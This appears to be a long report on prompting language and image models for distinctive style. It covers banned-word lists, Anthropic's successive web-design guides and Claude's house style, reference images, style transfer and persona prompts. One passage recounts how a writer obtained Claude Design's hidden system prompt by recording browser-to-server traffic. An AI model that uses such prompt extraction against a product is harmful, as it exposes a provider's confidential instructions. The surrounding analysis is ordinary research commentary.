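Paech and colleagues call the possible backfire the "Pink elephant problem", because it is hard not to think of a pink elephant when someone tells you not to. They cite *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato and colleagues, 2024). That paper is about keeping a chatbot away from a named topic, so it is only indirect evidence about avoiding words and punctuation.

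There is a plausible mechanism, though. A word that has already appeared in a text is more likely to appear again, and a ban has to mention the word. The instruction therefore has two opposite effects. Suppose that mentioning "tapestry" triples its odds and the words "do not use" divide them by ten. The odds fall to about a third of what they were. A weaker model, for which the same words only halve the odds, would use "tapestry" half as often again as if nobody had mentioned it. (These numbers are invented too.)

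The closest evidence in this report comes from Cho and colleagues, who put failed drafts in their prompts. The drafts helped the larger models, but smaller ones imitated them. A short list of banned words should be less risky, because it gives a model far less to copy than whole drafts do. Current models may also be better at following negative instructions, as the em dash announcement suggests.

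If mentioning a word does have a drawback, a long list is a poor choice, because it mentions hundreds of words the model would never have used in this piece and can only help with the few it would have used. A user could apply the approach of Paech and colleagues on a small scale by asking the model for ten pieces without a list, then banning only the phrases that recur. She could also say what she wants instead, such as a full stop where the model would put a dash.

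## A written guide for web page design

Language models have habits in web design that are as easy to spot as the em dashes in their prose. In late 2025, a typical page written by a model had text in the typeface Inter, a purple gradient on a white background and a standard layout. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote a style guide to prevent this and has rewritten it at least twice. Each version lists the habits Anthropic wants Claude to avoid, so together they give a rough history of Claude's default web design style.

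The guide is a skill, a text file of instructions that Claude opens when a task calls for it. When someone asks for a landing page, Claude reads the file and the text becomes part of the prompt, but Claude doesn't open it to help with an email. Anthropic chose not to put the guide in every system prompt because too much text in a prompt can make a model's work worse.

### Why the pages looked alike

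Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills*, a post from 12 November 2025, attributes the sameness to "distributional convergence". A model chooses tokens according to patterns in its training data, and most web pages in that data use safe designs that suit any site and offend nobody. Without other instructions, Claude produces similar designs.

This explains why Inter is common in Claude's pages, but not why nearly every page has it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of the pages in the training data use Inter and six other fonts have 10 percent each. A model that reproduced those frequencies would use Inter on 40 percent of its pages, so something has to exaggerate the preference. Preference training would do so, according to the formula that Zhang and colleagues derived for it. With γ at 2, Inter's share rises to 73 percent. The choices on a page also depend on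 one another. Once Claude has written the code for a purple gradient, the fonts that usually accompany purple gradients become more likely.

### What Anthropic told Claude to do

The advice goes back at least to 21 October 2025, when Anthropic's Prithvi Rajasekaran, in *Prompting for frontend aesthetics*, wrote that Claude knows a lot about design but makes safe choices unless someone encourages it to do otherwise. The November post includes a general prompt of about 400 tokens, which covers four areas:

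- **Type:** Choose "beautiful, unique, and interesting" fonts, and avoid generic ones such as Arial and Inter.
- **Colour:** Commit to one coherent look. Use dominant colours with sharp accents, and take ideas from the colour themes of code editors and from cultural styles.
- **Motion:** Plan one good page load, with elements appearing one after another, instead of scattering small effects.
- **Backgrounds:** Create depth with layered gradients or geometric patterns instead of a solid colour.

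The prompt also bans purple gradients on white, predictable layouts and "cookie-cutter" design. In the first version of the skill itself, *Frontend Design*, Anthropic asks for asymmetry, overlapping elements and diagonal flow, and suggests effects such as film grain and custom cursors. It also tells Claude to pick a clear direction, loud or minimal, and to decide what will make the page "UNFORGETTABLE".

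Anthropic shows a landing page, a blog and an admin dashboard, each made with and without the guide. The pages made with it have more distinctive type and stronger colour, and the dashboard changed to a dark theme. These examples show that the guide can change what Claude produces, but Anthropic chose them, and the post doesn't report how many pages Anthropic generated or how often people preferred the new ones.

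Anthropic also noticed that a separate prompt about fonts alone seemed to improve other parts of the design. The Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues would predict this. Unusual fonts are probably more common on carefully designed pages, so asking for one makes the other features of such pages more likely.

### Adjectives, principles and exact values

Anthropic recommends instructions at the "right altitude", between vague guidance that assumes the model shares the writer's taste and rigid detail such as hex codes for colours.

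Suppose a small ferry company wants a website. "Make it elegant and modern" leaves almost every choice open, and the model will probably fill the gaps with its defaults, since plenty of pages in Inter could pass as elegant and modern. "Background #0B3C49, buttons #F2A541, headings in Archivo at weight 800" settles those three choices. A principle such as "Use one dominant colour and one accent, and take both from the boats" falls between the two. It rules out a purple gradient for a company with no purple boats, and it would give a company with different-coloured boats a different page.

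The best level of detail depends on how many different pages the guide has to cover. A company that wants all its pages to match should give exact values, and Anthropic suggests putting the company's design system into a skill. In a guide for everyone, exact values would become a new default, with the same blue-green background on every customer's site. Exact bans cause less trouble, because a rule against the font Inter still leaves thousands of others.

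Anthropic's font prompt mixes these levels. It names five kinds of font to avoid and others to use, and it requires text sizes to jump by a factor of three or more instead of 1.5. The size rule is specific enough to check in the code but doesn't fix any size or font, so it is more useful in a shared guide than "bold type" or a list of pixel sizes.

The adjectives in the general prompt are weaker. Any font might be "beautiful, unique, and interesting", so the ban that follows those words probably provides most of the instruction's information.

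### From Inter to Space Grotesk

Anthropic ends the general prompt by admitting that Claude still tends to settle on common choices "(Space Grotesk, for example)" and telling it to think outside the box. Space Grotesk is another sans-serif font, which Claude switched to after Anthropic banned the usual choice.

Anthropic's own advice may be part of the cause. The font prompt, printed earlier in the same post, recommends Space Grotesk for a "code aesthetic". But the general prompt mentions the font only as something to avoid, so if Claude kept choosing it with that prompt too, the recommendation can't be the whole explanation.

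Banning a font can create a new default that no one recommended. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without a guide Claude would use Inter on 80 percent of pages, Space Grotesk on 8 percent, Playfair Display on 4 percent and eight other fonts on 1 percent each. If a ban removes Inter and the others grow in proportion, Space Grotesk rises to 40 percent of pages, Playfair Display to 20 percent and each of the other eight to 5 percent.

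| Fonts banned | Most common font | Its share of pages | Chance that two pages have the same font |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inter | 80% | 65% |
| Inter | Space Grotesk | 40% | 22% |
| Inter and Space Grotesk | Playfair Display | 33% | 17% |

In this example, banning Inter replaces one default font with another, but it also makes the pages much more varied, an improvement you would miss if you checked only which font is most common. A second ban helps far less, so a longer list of banned fonts soon stops being worth the space.

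Instructions such as "No design should be the same", from the first skill, are also hard for Claude to follow. Without memory or notes, it doesn't know what it designed in earlier conversations, so it can pick the same seemingly unusual font every time. A user who wants variety could have a program choose a font at random from a long list and put only that name in the prompt.

### The cream page

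Anthropic later replaced most of the guide, probably around early June 2026. TrueFoundry's registry entry for Anthropic's *frontend-design* (2026), added on 5 June, still has the original description, but a security scan by agentskill.sh on 10 June quotes a sentence from the rewritten text. The registry could have used an old copy, so the rewrite may be earlier. Anthropic then revised the guide again. A directory page for Anthropic's *Frontend Design* gives 21 August as the last update of this further revision, and a full copy taken from Anthropic's repository on 10 September has the same text.

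| Version | Date | Defaults that Anthropic names |
|---|---|---|
| November prompt | 12 November 2025 | Inter, Roboto, Arial and system fonts; purple gradients on white; Space Grotesk |
| June version | By 10 June 2026 | Cream background, high-contrast serif headlines and a terracotta accent; near-black background with one acid-green or vermilion accent; newspaper-like columns with thin rules |
| August version | Probably by 21 August 2026 | The same three, plus identical rounded cards with soft grey shadows, and small habits such as all-caps labels above headings and arrows on buttons |

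Anthropic doesn't mention Inter or purple gradients in either rewrite. Perhaps newer models had stopped using them, or perhaps the writers preferred to keep the words out of the prompt.

In the June version of *Frontend Design*, Anthropic also changes the remedy, telling Claude to find ideas in the subject of the page, including its materials, instruments and vocabulary. This is a better way to get variety than telling Claude to be surprising, because "Think outside the box" is the same instruction for every client, while a page about ferries gives Claude different material from a page about tax software.

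Claude then has to write a short plan before any code, with four to six colours as hex codes, the fonts and their roles, a layout sketched in text characters, and one "signature" element that people will remember. Anthropic kept exact values like these out of the shared guide, but here Claude chooses them for a single page. Next, it has to imagine a similar brief and check whether it would produce a similar design. If so, it must revise the plan and explain the change. This gives Claude a rough way to notice its own defaults without remembering earlier conversations.

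It is uncertain whether Claude is a good enough critic for this to work. In an engineering post on longer projects, Anthropic reports that tuning a separate model to be sceptical is much easier than making a model critical of its own work, but that even the separate model tends to judge machine-made work generously.

The August version, which Anthropic's *frontend-design skill* preserves in full, is more restrained. It calls for aesthetic risk only "if justified", whereas the June version called for "one real aesthetic risk". The plan no longer includes a signature element, though one element should still stand out, and the whole page may use a single typeface. The August version also has more precise rules. Lines should be shorter than 80 characters, numbered markers should appear only where the content is a sequence, and a heading shouldn't have one word in italics or a different colour.

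Both rewrites also cover the words on the page, because filler text can look as generic as a filler layout. For example, a button should read "Save changes" instead of "Submit", and an error message should explain how to fix the problem without apologising. A reader can check most of these rules by looking at the page, unlike "surprise and delight" in the November prompt.

The growing list of prohibited details is a little surprising, because Anthropic's general advice has moved in the opposite direction. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* recommends replacing some rules with trust in the model's judgement. Its example is about code comments, though, where the rules were too strong for some cases. With a default style, the problem is that the model's judgement leads it to choose the same style too often.

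### Did the guide create the new defaults?

Several habits on the later lists resemble things Anthropic had earlier recommended.

| Earlier advice | Later warning |
|---|---|
| Playfair Display and Crimson Pro for an editorial look (November font prompt) | High-contrast serif headlines on cream (June) |
| Dominant colours with sharp accents, and ideas from code editors' themes (November prompt) | Near-black background with one bright accent (June) |
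| Layered gradients instead of solid backgrounds (November prompt) | Gradient washes as decoration (August) |
| A separate typeface for captions or data, if needed (June) | Monospaced type for small data labels (August) |
| Scroll-triggered reveals and hover effects as options (June) | Sections that fade and slide in, and hover effects on every card (August) |

If Claude follows a piece of advice on every page, the result becomes a habit that the next version of the guide has to prohibit. The resemblance doesn't prove that this happened, because designers also recommend serif headlines and sharp accents for good reasons, and a model could have learned to overuse them without reading any guide.

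The evidence that the model itself changed is better for the cream page. In its documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes a "consistent default house style" with cream backgrounds, serif headlines, italic accents and terracotta or amber. It gives the cream's hex code as #F4F1EA, the same code as in the June guide. The style appears in slide decks as well as web pages, and Anthropic calls it persistent. Since the model has this style even without a guide in its prompt, the guide can't be directly responsible for it.

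The previous model, Opus 4.7, already had the same look. Muzli's *Claude Design, One Week In*, a set of tips for designers, describes cream, serif type and terracotta as its house style. A summary in jc-aiwiki's *claude prompting best practices* dates Anthropic's guidance on that model's design defaults to 17 April 2026, about seven weeks before the rewritten guide. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists design defaults among the differences between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, which suggests that Anthropic expects them to change between models.

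Anthropic's original explanation doesn't fit this change well. Safe choices on the web could explain Inter and purple gradients, but most websites did not turn cream in half a year. Later training is a more likely cause. The August guide gives a hex code for the terracotta, #D97757, and identifies it as an accent colour from Anthropic's own products. One guess is that the company's designs, or the tastes of people who work with them, influenced the training. Another is that Anthropic trained newer models on pages made with the older guide, in which case the guide would have affected the defaults indirectly.

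The guide and the models therefore probably account for different habits. The model seems to have switched to Space Grotesk because a ban ruled out its first choice. The cream page seems to come mainly from the newer models. The monospaced labels and hover effects could come from either the guide or the models.

According to Muzli, the instruction "Don't use cream backgrounds" tends to produce some other default, which fits what happened with Space Grotesk. Describing a concrete alternative works better, such as pale silver-grey deepening into blue-grey, with slightly rounded corners and an angular sans-serif font. Muzli also recommends naming a cultural style, such as "Swiss editorial", and Anthropic's November post does something similar with a fantasy role-playing theme of parchment and ornate borders. This advice is based on users' and developers' impressions, without counts. A named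 style also has its own most likely version, so ten "Swiss editorial" pages may look much alike.

### Claude Design's longer prompt

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Design, which ran on Opus 4.7 and let users work with Claude on designs, prototypes and slides. In *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, Valiukas describes recording the traffic between his browser and Anthropic's servers while the product built a website, and finding the system prompt in it. The prompt was 30,240 characters long (about 8,500 tokens), roughly twenty times the length of the November prompt.

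This prompt bans fonts including Inter, Roboto, Arial and now Fraunces, a serif that Anthropic's documentation lists as part of the cream house style. It also bans aggressive gradients and rounded boxes with a coloured left border. When nothing else settles the style, it calls for whites with a saturation below 0.02 and no more than two accent colours, which must have the same chroma, or strength of colour. It leaves the hue of the accents open but names Helvetica as the fallback font.

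The guide also includes instructions for Claude to ask at least ten questions before it starts and to offer three or more variations, from simple to ambitious. The questions can supply information about the client that no general guide contains. PersonaMail's questions seem to have improved its first drafts in the same way. The variations let the user choose the final design instead of leaving the choice to the model.

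Valiukas pasted in a 350-word pitch for a fictional company that runs corporate surf retreats in Portugal. The pitch didn't mention colours or fonts. Claude's site had headlines in Instrument Serif and a palette of bone, ink and terracotta. Valiukas counts the fonts as a success because none is on the banned list. But Fraunces was unavailable, so Claude picked another serif and kept the rest of its house style.

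A single site is weak evidence, and this one is especially hard to interpret because its colours could have come from the subject. Anthropic considers the house style suitable for hospitality, and terracotta is a reasonable choice for Portugal. A dashboard for a bank would be a better test, because the subject could hardly explain bone and terracotta there.

Valiukas argues that most of the quality comes from the prompt, together with the product's tools and a second Claude that checks the work, and that anyone could copy the approach. He didn't generate the same site from the same pitch without the prompt, so we can't tell from his post how much the prompt added. In his session, the checker caught a broken photo. Catching such errors improves the site but has little to do with taste.

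### Thirty comparisons and a model as judge

Justin Wetch rewrote Anthropic's guide and compared pages made with his version to pages made with the original, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The judge picked a winner in 28 of 30 comparisons and chose the page made with Wetch's version in 21 of those 28, or 75 percent. If the two guides were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 80 tests. The data are compatible with a true win rate of about 57 to 87 percent.

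So the wording of a guide probably matters, at least with this judge. The rewrite helped larger models less, perhaps because they could already interpret the original text. But the 30 comparisons were divided among several models, which leaves too few per model to be sure of the pattern.

The test compared two guides, so it can't show whether either is better than no guide. It also used no human judges. The pages were made by Claude models and judged by a Claude model, which may share their taste. If the judge rates pages with cream backgrounds higher, a guide that produces more of them will win. General leniency towards machine-made work matters less, since it would favour both pages equally.

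Comparing pages in pairs also can't detect sameness across sites, the problem Anthropic set out to solve. A guide could give every client the same attractive cream page, and those pages could still win every comparison, because the judge never sees the other clients' sites.

Tessl, a registry of skills, reports an average score of 97 percent over three scenarios for the newer text of *frontend-design*, marked "1.27x". If that means 1.27 times the score without the skill, Claude scored about 76 percent on its own. Three scenarios are very few, though, and a score of this kind may depend more on following the guide than on producing a good design.

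Anthropic now provides a tool that could fill some of the gaps, although its judges are again models. *Improving skill-creator* describes how a model compares the results of two versions of a skill, or the results with and without a skill, and isn't told which is which. Users can also repeat a test after a model update to find out whether a skill is still necessary. For example, a guide against purple gradients is of little use once a new model defaults to cream.

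An experiment to separate the effects of guides and models would need to give an older and a newer Claude model the same varied briefs with no guide, with the November prompt and with the August version. A program could count the fonts and colours. If the newer model produced cream pages equally often in all three conditions, neither guide would be causing or preventing them. People who didn't know how the pages were made could then judge which page suits a given client better, and which set of ten pages, made for ten different clients, looks least like the work of one designer.

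## Reference images: showing a look instead of describing it

Many models now accept images in the prompt. A picture can show details that a written guide rarely specifies, such as the spacing, the exact shade of grey and the weight of every line. The model then has to infer which of these details the user wants.

*AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without a reference image. Models were given 300 requests for slides, posters, dashboards and web pages, and had to write each one as code for a browser to display. Each request lists the text, data and sections the page needs, with at most one broad hint about style, such as a warm palette. For each request, several models each wrote three pages from the text alone and three with a reference image added, and the scores are averages over each set of three.

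An image generator, GPT-Image-2, made each reference from the same request, with a fixed instruction to aim for a contemporary editorial look. The design therefore comes from another model and doesn't reflect any particular user's taste. The picture may also contain misspelled words or wrong figures, so the model writing the code has to take its facts from the text and its design from the picture.

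Another model then judged each page by answering about 36 yes-or-no questions. The questions cover content (whether the required elements are there and complete), layout (how they are arranged) and style (visual hierarchy, type, colour and finish). The judge isn't given the reference image, so "style" here means quality, and a page could score well without resembling the image. The table shows the percentage of questions passed without and with the image.

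| Model | Content | Layout | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.3 → 82.4 | 68.1 → 89.9 | 52.8 → 57.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0 → 86.4 | 64.9 → 89.8 | 46.7 → 55.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.7 → 85.1 | 83.3 → 87.6 | 53.5 → 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.8 → 62.0 | 34.9 → 64.6 | 19.3 → 38.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.3 → 52.9 | 24.0 → 51.3 | 13.2 → 29.9 |

The image helped most with layout, probably because a model writing code sets each position line by line without seeing the page, and a picture shows it a complete arrangement. Qwen3.8, which already arranged pages well, gained little.

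But the image lowered Claude's score for tables and charts, which a program checks separately, from 87.7 to 73.8. Perhaps Claude sometimes drew a chart as fixed shapes, as in the picture, instead of building the working chart the request required. Gao and colleagues found this fault in models they had trained to reproduce pictures, but they didn't report checking Claude's pages for it.

No model reached 60 percent for style, but the standard is very strict. In the one complete checklist that Gao and colleagues print, five of the 12 style questions are about whether the page matches a professional studio's released work, such as whether a designer taking over "would change nothing" about the colours. A page that failed those five and passed the other seven would score 58 percent, almost exactly GPT-5.5's result. The models may be producing tidy but unfinished pages, or the judge may almost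 never pass a page on those five questions. Scores for pages by professional designers would help show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't include any.

### What training added to the picture

Gao and colleagues also trained the two smaller Qwen3-VL models, first on 3,000 example pages written by GPT-5.5. They then had the models write pages for about 7,400 more requests and reinforced the pages that scored best. Some of the scores came from questions based on the reference image.

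The 8-billion-parameter model's average score across content, layout and style was 25.2 with text alone, 44.7 with an image, and 75.8 with an image after training. Adding the image therefore accounted for only about two-fifths of the total improvement. After training, removing the image lowered the score by just 1 point, compared with 10 for GPT-5.5 and nearly 20 for the untrained model, because the weights now held most of what the image had supplied.

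This suggests that the smaller models struggled because they couldn't make full use of a good reference. It doesn't explain the limit on style, because the larger trained model scored 56.0, slightly below GPT-5.5 with only a picture in its prompt. The training may have been poorly suited to raising the score further, because GPT-5.5 wrote the example pages and answered the image-based questions, and most of the 10 to 20 questions for each page were about arrangement, with only one or two about things like colour and shadow.

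Gao and colleagues built the test, the measure and two of the competing models, so outside confirmation would be valuable. As a precaution, they used 50 separate requests to develop the procedure for writing questions, then left it unchanged for the main test. In a blinded study, people preferred the page with the higher average score in 81 percent of comparisons. Agreement was 67 percent when the scores were less than 5 points apart and 80 percent when they were 5 to 15 points apart. The image raised GPT-5.5's average by 10 points, which people would probably notice, but the 2-point difference in style between GPT-5.5 and the trained model means very little.

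### How an image generator borrows a style

People who give an image generator a style reference usually want a new subject that looks as if the same person had made it. Repeating a description often doesn't achieve this. In *Style Aligned Image Generation via Shared Attention*, Hertz, Voynov and colleagues (2023) asked for several objects in "minimal origami" style and got pictures that didn't match one another. Text also failed to reproduce the style of Bruegel's *The Tower of Babel*, although the model had learned the painting.

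The StyleAligned method works on diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. It needs no training for a new style.

1. At each step, every small region of the picture updates itself using information from the other regions. Each region has a query, a key and a value. The model compares a region's query with all the keys, then mixes the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. This is called self-attention.
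2. StyleAligned generates the reference and the new picture together. It adds the reference's keys and values to the new picture's own, so each region of the new picture can also draw on the reference. The reference doesn't draw on the new picture.
3. This alone transfers too little style, probably because the new picture's regions pay too little attention to the reference. StyleAligned therefore rescales the new picture's queries and keys to have the same average and spread as the reference's.

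In symbols, with r for the reference, t for the new picture and a hat for rescaled quantities, each update is

Attention(Q̂ₜ, [Kᵣ, K̂ₜ], [Vᵣ, Vₜ])

To use an existing picture as the reference, StyleAligned first runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the noise and the steps that would have produced it.

To some extent, each part of the new image borrows its style from the corresponding part of the reference. When Hertz and colleagues generated a rhino in the style of a giraffe picture, the rhino's body drew mainly on the giraffe's body, and the new background mainly on the original background. People preferred StyleAligned's sets of pictures to those from two methods that fine-tuned the same model on the single reference picture, in 67 percent of comparisons with one method and 61 percent with the other.

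StyleAligned requires access to the model's internal calculations, so someone using a commercial image generator through a chat window can't apply it. Researchers have also had to adapt the idea to newer models. *AlignedGen* (2025), for example, redesigns attention sharing for diffusion transformers, which organise attention differently.

### When the subject comes along with the style

If a region of the new image can take on the reference's texture, it can also take on its objects. Researchers call this content leakage, which *CLeaR* (2026) defines as objects, layouts or meanings from the reference appearing in the output. Gemini 3 Pro did something similar in text when it copied sentences from product reviews. When Hertz and colleagues let all the pictures in a set share attention with one another, green paint from a dinosaur appeared on the unicorns. This is one reason StyleAligned shares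 attention with only one reference.

Very famous pictures cause a worse problem. With Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the reference, the model produced something almost identical to the painting instead of what was requested. Hertz and colleagues suspect that a famous picture produces unusually high matching scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has a score of 6 for a patch of the reference and 2 for a patch of its own picture. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so the reference gets 98 percent of the weight. To counter this, they multiply the reference's scores by a number below 1. Multiplying by 0.5 lowers the 6 to 3 and the reference's share to 73 percent.

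In *Only-Style*, Aravanis, Filntisis and colleagues (2025) measured how often leakage happens. They generated pictures of one object in the style of a picture of another, then used a vision-language model to check whether each object was present.

| Method | Reference's object reported | Requested object reported |
|---|---|---|
| No style reference | 16.7% | 96.3% |
| StyleAligned | 41.7% | 85.0% |
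| InstantStyle | 20.7% | 94.0% |
| Only-Style | 17.0% | 95.7% |

The pictures in the first row had no reference to leak from, yet the judge still reported the other object in one out of six. StyleAligned's leakage is therefore closer to 25 percent than 42 percent.

Only-Style, a modification of StyleAligned by Aravanis and colleagues, finds the parts of the reference that show its subject and reduces their influence. It searches for the smallest reduction that removes visible leakage. This keeps more of the style than weakening the whole reference. When the team weakened InstantStyle's reference until its leakage disappeared, the images lost some of the style too.

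### Measuring the look apart from the subject

Leakage also makes style hard to measure, because a picture that copies the reference's subject will resemble the reference in almost any general comparison. Hertz and colleagues tried to avoid this by comparing pictures with DINO, an image model they expected to distinguish styles better than CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text. Aravanis and colleagues found that DINO's scores also rise with leakage, so part of StyleAligned's high consistency score may come from copied objects.

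One alternative is an embedding trained specifically on style. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an encoder called CSD, which learns to place pictures close together when they share a label. According to *MegaStyle* (2026), these labels are too coarse because they are artists, mediums and movements. Two paintings by one artist may look very different, but CSD learns to treat them as alike.

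*Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (Lin, Wang and Zhao, 2026) uses several scores instead of one. The first is CSD similarity to subject-free examples of the style, so that copying the reference's subject raises the score less. For the leakage score, a vision-language model lists the objects in the reference and in the output. The score is the share of the reference's objects that reappear, excluding the object the user asked for. If the reference shows a guitar, a stool and a lamp, and the output shows a fox beside the lamp, the score is one third. Another score checks that the requested subject is present and has the right attributes.

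The table shows four of the eight methods they compared, including their own, ProStyle. The last two columns show how often 26 people chose each method's picture for its style and for its overall suitability.

| Method | Style similarity | Requested subject | Reference objects copied | Chosen for style | Chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 0.410 | 0.613 | 17.8% | 50.5% | 10.8% |
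| InstantStyle | 0.409 | 0.704 | 4.6% | 36.9% | 14.9% |
| StyleStudio | 0.322 | 0.790 | 2.4% | 17.6% | 14.4% |
| ProStyle | 0.408 | 0.773 | 2.5% | 42.3% | 50.9% |

IP-Adapter scored highest on style similarity, but it copied about seven times as many objects as ProStyle, and people rarely considered its pictures suitable. StyleStudio copied the fewest objects but lost much of the style. ProStyle did well on both measures, although 40 of the 50 test styles were also in its training data, and the methods used different underlying image models.

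### What current image generators can do

Current generators such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro accept several reference pictures along with a written request. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) tests how well models combine them. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, GPT-Image-2 scored 88.8 out of 100, Nano Banana Pro 85.1 and FLUX.2, the best open model, 51.3. The commercial models followed instructions well and produced attractive pictures, but they did worse at avoiding unrequested changes. The benchmark's analysis suggests that even strong models may copy the wrong details.

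These scores cover much more than style, so they don't show how faithfully GPT-Image-2 reproduces a particular look. Older tests are little help, because *MultiBanana* (2025) found that the previous generation of commercial models already scored close to the maximum on two of them. *TeleStyle V2* (2026) compares a specialised style-transfer model with Nano Banana Pro but withholds the figures. The specialised model won so often that the researchers suspected a bias in their test set, and they claim only that the two models are almost equal.

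Leakage still occurs in newer models. *Salvation Lies Within* (2026) shows an example from an existing method running on FLUX.2-Klein, a small and fast generator. The method received cyberpunk references and a request for mountains at sunrise, and it added a cyberpunk woman to the scene.

### Which part of the picture is the style?

Some of these failures have a simpler cause than the mechanics of attention. A single picture isn't enough to determine which of its features make up the style.

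Suppose someone uploads an 1880s painting of a harbour, in slate blue and orange with thick brushstrokes, and asks for "a bicycle in this style". If she means the palette, a smooth digital drawing of a bicycle in slate blue and orange would do. If she means the brushwork, the bicycle could be green, as long as the paint looks thick. If she means the period, she may expect a penny-farthing, and if she means the subject, she may want the bicycle leaning against a harbour wall. She may want one or more of these four features, which gives 15 possible meanings. The painting fits all of them, so the model has to guess, probably by following what people most often mean by "style".

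A second picture can rule out most of the 15. Suppose she adds an orchard from the 1880s in pink and green, also with thick brushstrokes. If both pictures have everything she wants, she can't mean the palette or the harbour. A third picture, of a petrol station in the 1960s in red and white, rules out the period too.

| What she provides | Meanings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Harbour | 15 |
| Harbour and orchard | 3 (brushwork, period or both) |
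| Harbour, orchard and petrol station | 1 (brushwork) |
| Harbour and "Copy only the brushwork" | 1 (brushwork) |

The sentence can replace two extra pictures if she knows she likes the brushwork and has a word for it. Otherwise, more pictures are useful. As with samples of prose, they should differ in everything except the style she wants, or a model could treat another shared feature, such as a high horizon, as part of that style. But an image model may not pick out what the pictures have in common. It could blend them instead and put the bicycle in an orchard by the sea.

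Lin and colleagues applied the same logic in training. They showed ProStyle pairs of pictures in one style with different subjects and backgrounds, so copying the reference's subject wouldn't help it produce the second picture. When they trained it with the same picture as both reference and target, style similarity rose from 0.408 to 0.455, but the share of copied objects roughly tripled. (It rose from 2.5 percent to 7.2 percent according to their table, or 9.4 percent according to their text.)

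A sentence in the prompt only helps if the model gives it enough weight against the reference image. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the reference is a yellow guitar made of layered paper and the prompt asks for a red fox. Most of the other methods carried the guitar's yellow over to the fox. This was a mistake because the prompt specified red, but yellow would have been a reasonable guess if the prompt had asked only for "a fox".

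## Personas: asking for the work of a particular kind of artist

A persona can be a few words long, because the model fills in the details. Someone has to find or make an exemplar, and a style guide takes some thought to write.

People use the word for three rather different requests. Imagine a restaurant that wants two sentences about its fish soup for the menu.

| Kind of persona | Prompt | What the model has to supply |
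|---|---|---|
| Named artist | "Write in the style of Elizabeth David." | Which of her habits to copy, and from which books |
| Expert role | "You are an award-winning food writer." | Nearly everything about the style |
| Invented character | "You cooked on trawlers out of Grimsby for thirty years, and you distrust garnish." | How a trawler cook writes |

Elizabeth David wrote well-known books on Mediterranean cooking, so her name points to prose that a model has probably read. (A prompt can also add excerpts to the name, as in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which makes it partly an exemplar.)

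Experts don't all write alike, so the expert role is mostly a request for good work, much as "beautiful, unique, and interesting" was in Anthropic's design prompt. *Dancing With Chains* (2025) prints the instructions for a web design tool, which tell the model that it is "an exceptional web designer and developer with millennia of experience". The same instructions tell the model to follow the client's colours, fonts and purpose, which determine much more of the page's design than the expert role does.

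The trawler cook's biography doesn't define a style, but the words "you distrust garnish" express a preference and would work just as well in a style guide.

### What a short phrase can call up

The best argument for personas is that the choices in a style depend on one another. One line of prompt about the trawler cook might produce short sentences, exact quantities and some impatience with the customer, each of which a style guide would have to list. The persona also helps with cases the prompt doesn't cover. If the restaurant adds a lemon tart to the menu, a rule about fish soup won't help, but the model can still base its description on what the cook would say. This ability to handle new cases is close to what this report means by taste.

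The same shortcut can produce a caricature, even if the model knows a lot about trawler cooks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five habits is found in 60 percent of them, independently of the others. A model that always picks the likelier option will give its cook all five every time, though only about 8 percent of real cooks (0.6⁵) have them all. Each choice is reasonable, but together they describe an unusual person who seems typical.

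Researchers have reported this kind of flattening mostly in simulations of social groups. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) cites several studies in which persona prompts misrepresented identities or led to stereotypes. It is reasonable to expect something similar when the group is "poets" or "Scandinavian designers", though those studies don't show it.

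### Whitman by name

*Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) tested prompts that gave a person's name and very little else. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 300 poems in the style of Walt Whitman and 300 in the style of William Wordsworth, using topic keywords from the real poems. Each also wrote 3,000 tweets as Donald Trump and 3,000 as Barack Obama. Alsadhan considered adding instructions about diction and sentence structure but left them out to see what the models would do with the name alone.

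The imitations were easy to detect. A classifier with only eight features was about as accurate as a neural network that read the text. Its most useful feature was perplexity, because the models wrote more regular, predictable text than the people did. That could come from the models' default style and have little to do with Whitman, but the vocabulary figures are more specific. Alsadhan reports the number of words in each set of 300 poems and the share that were distinct, and multiplying the two gives a rough count of the different words in each set.

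| Style | The poet's own poems | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitman | 7,400 | 6,900 | 6,300 | 3,300 |
| Wordsworth | 6,600 | 5,500 | 5,100 | 3,000 |

Claude used fewer than half as many different words as either poet, in sets of nearly the same length. This looks like the caricature problem applied to a single writer. The model seems to reuse a small stock of words that it associates with the name, which a reader couldn't notice from one poem.

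Zeng and Nini found the opposite for GPT-4o's imitations of ordinary writers, which had a more varied vocabulary than the originals. Both results can be true if a model avoids repeating itself within a text but uses the same words again in the next one. Some of the gap between the model and Whitman may also come from the keywords, which give a model much less to write about than Whitman had.

The models' error was more obvious in the tweets, where they used words that were too long for Trump. Words in Trump's real tweets averaged 4.6 letters, and those in Obama's averaged 5.3. When the models wrote as Trump, their words averaged 5.3 to 5.6 letters, at least as long as Obama's. The models' tweets were all about economics and healthcare, subjects with many long words, which may explain part of the difference.

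In an older test, *Bits of Grass*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed to write poetry in a requested author's style even with 17 of the author's poems in the prompt. Both experiments used models that are now old and relied on automatic measures, so they don't show whether a reader would find a current model's imitation of Whitman convincing.

### Experts and correct answers

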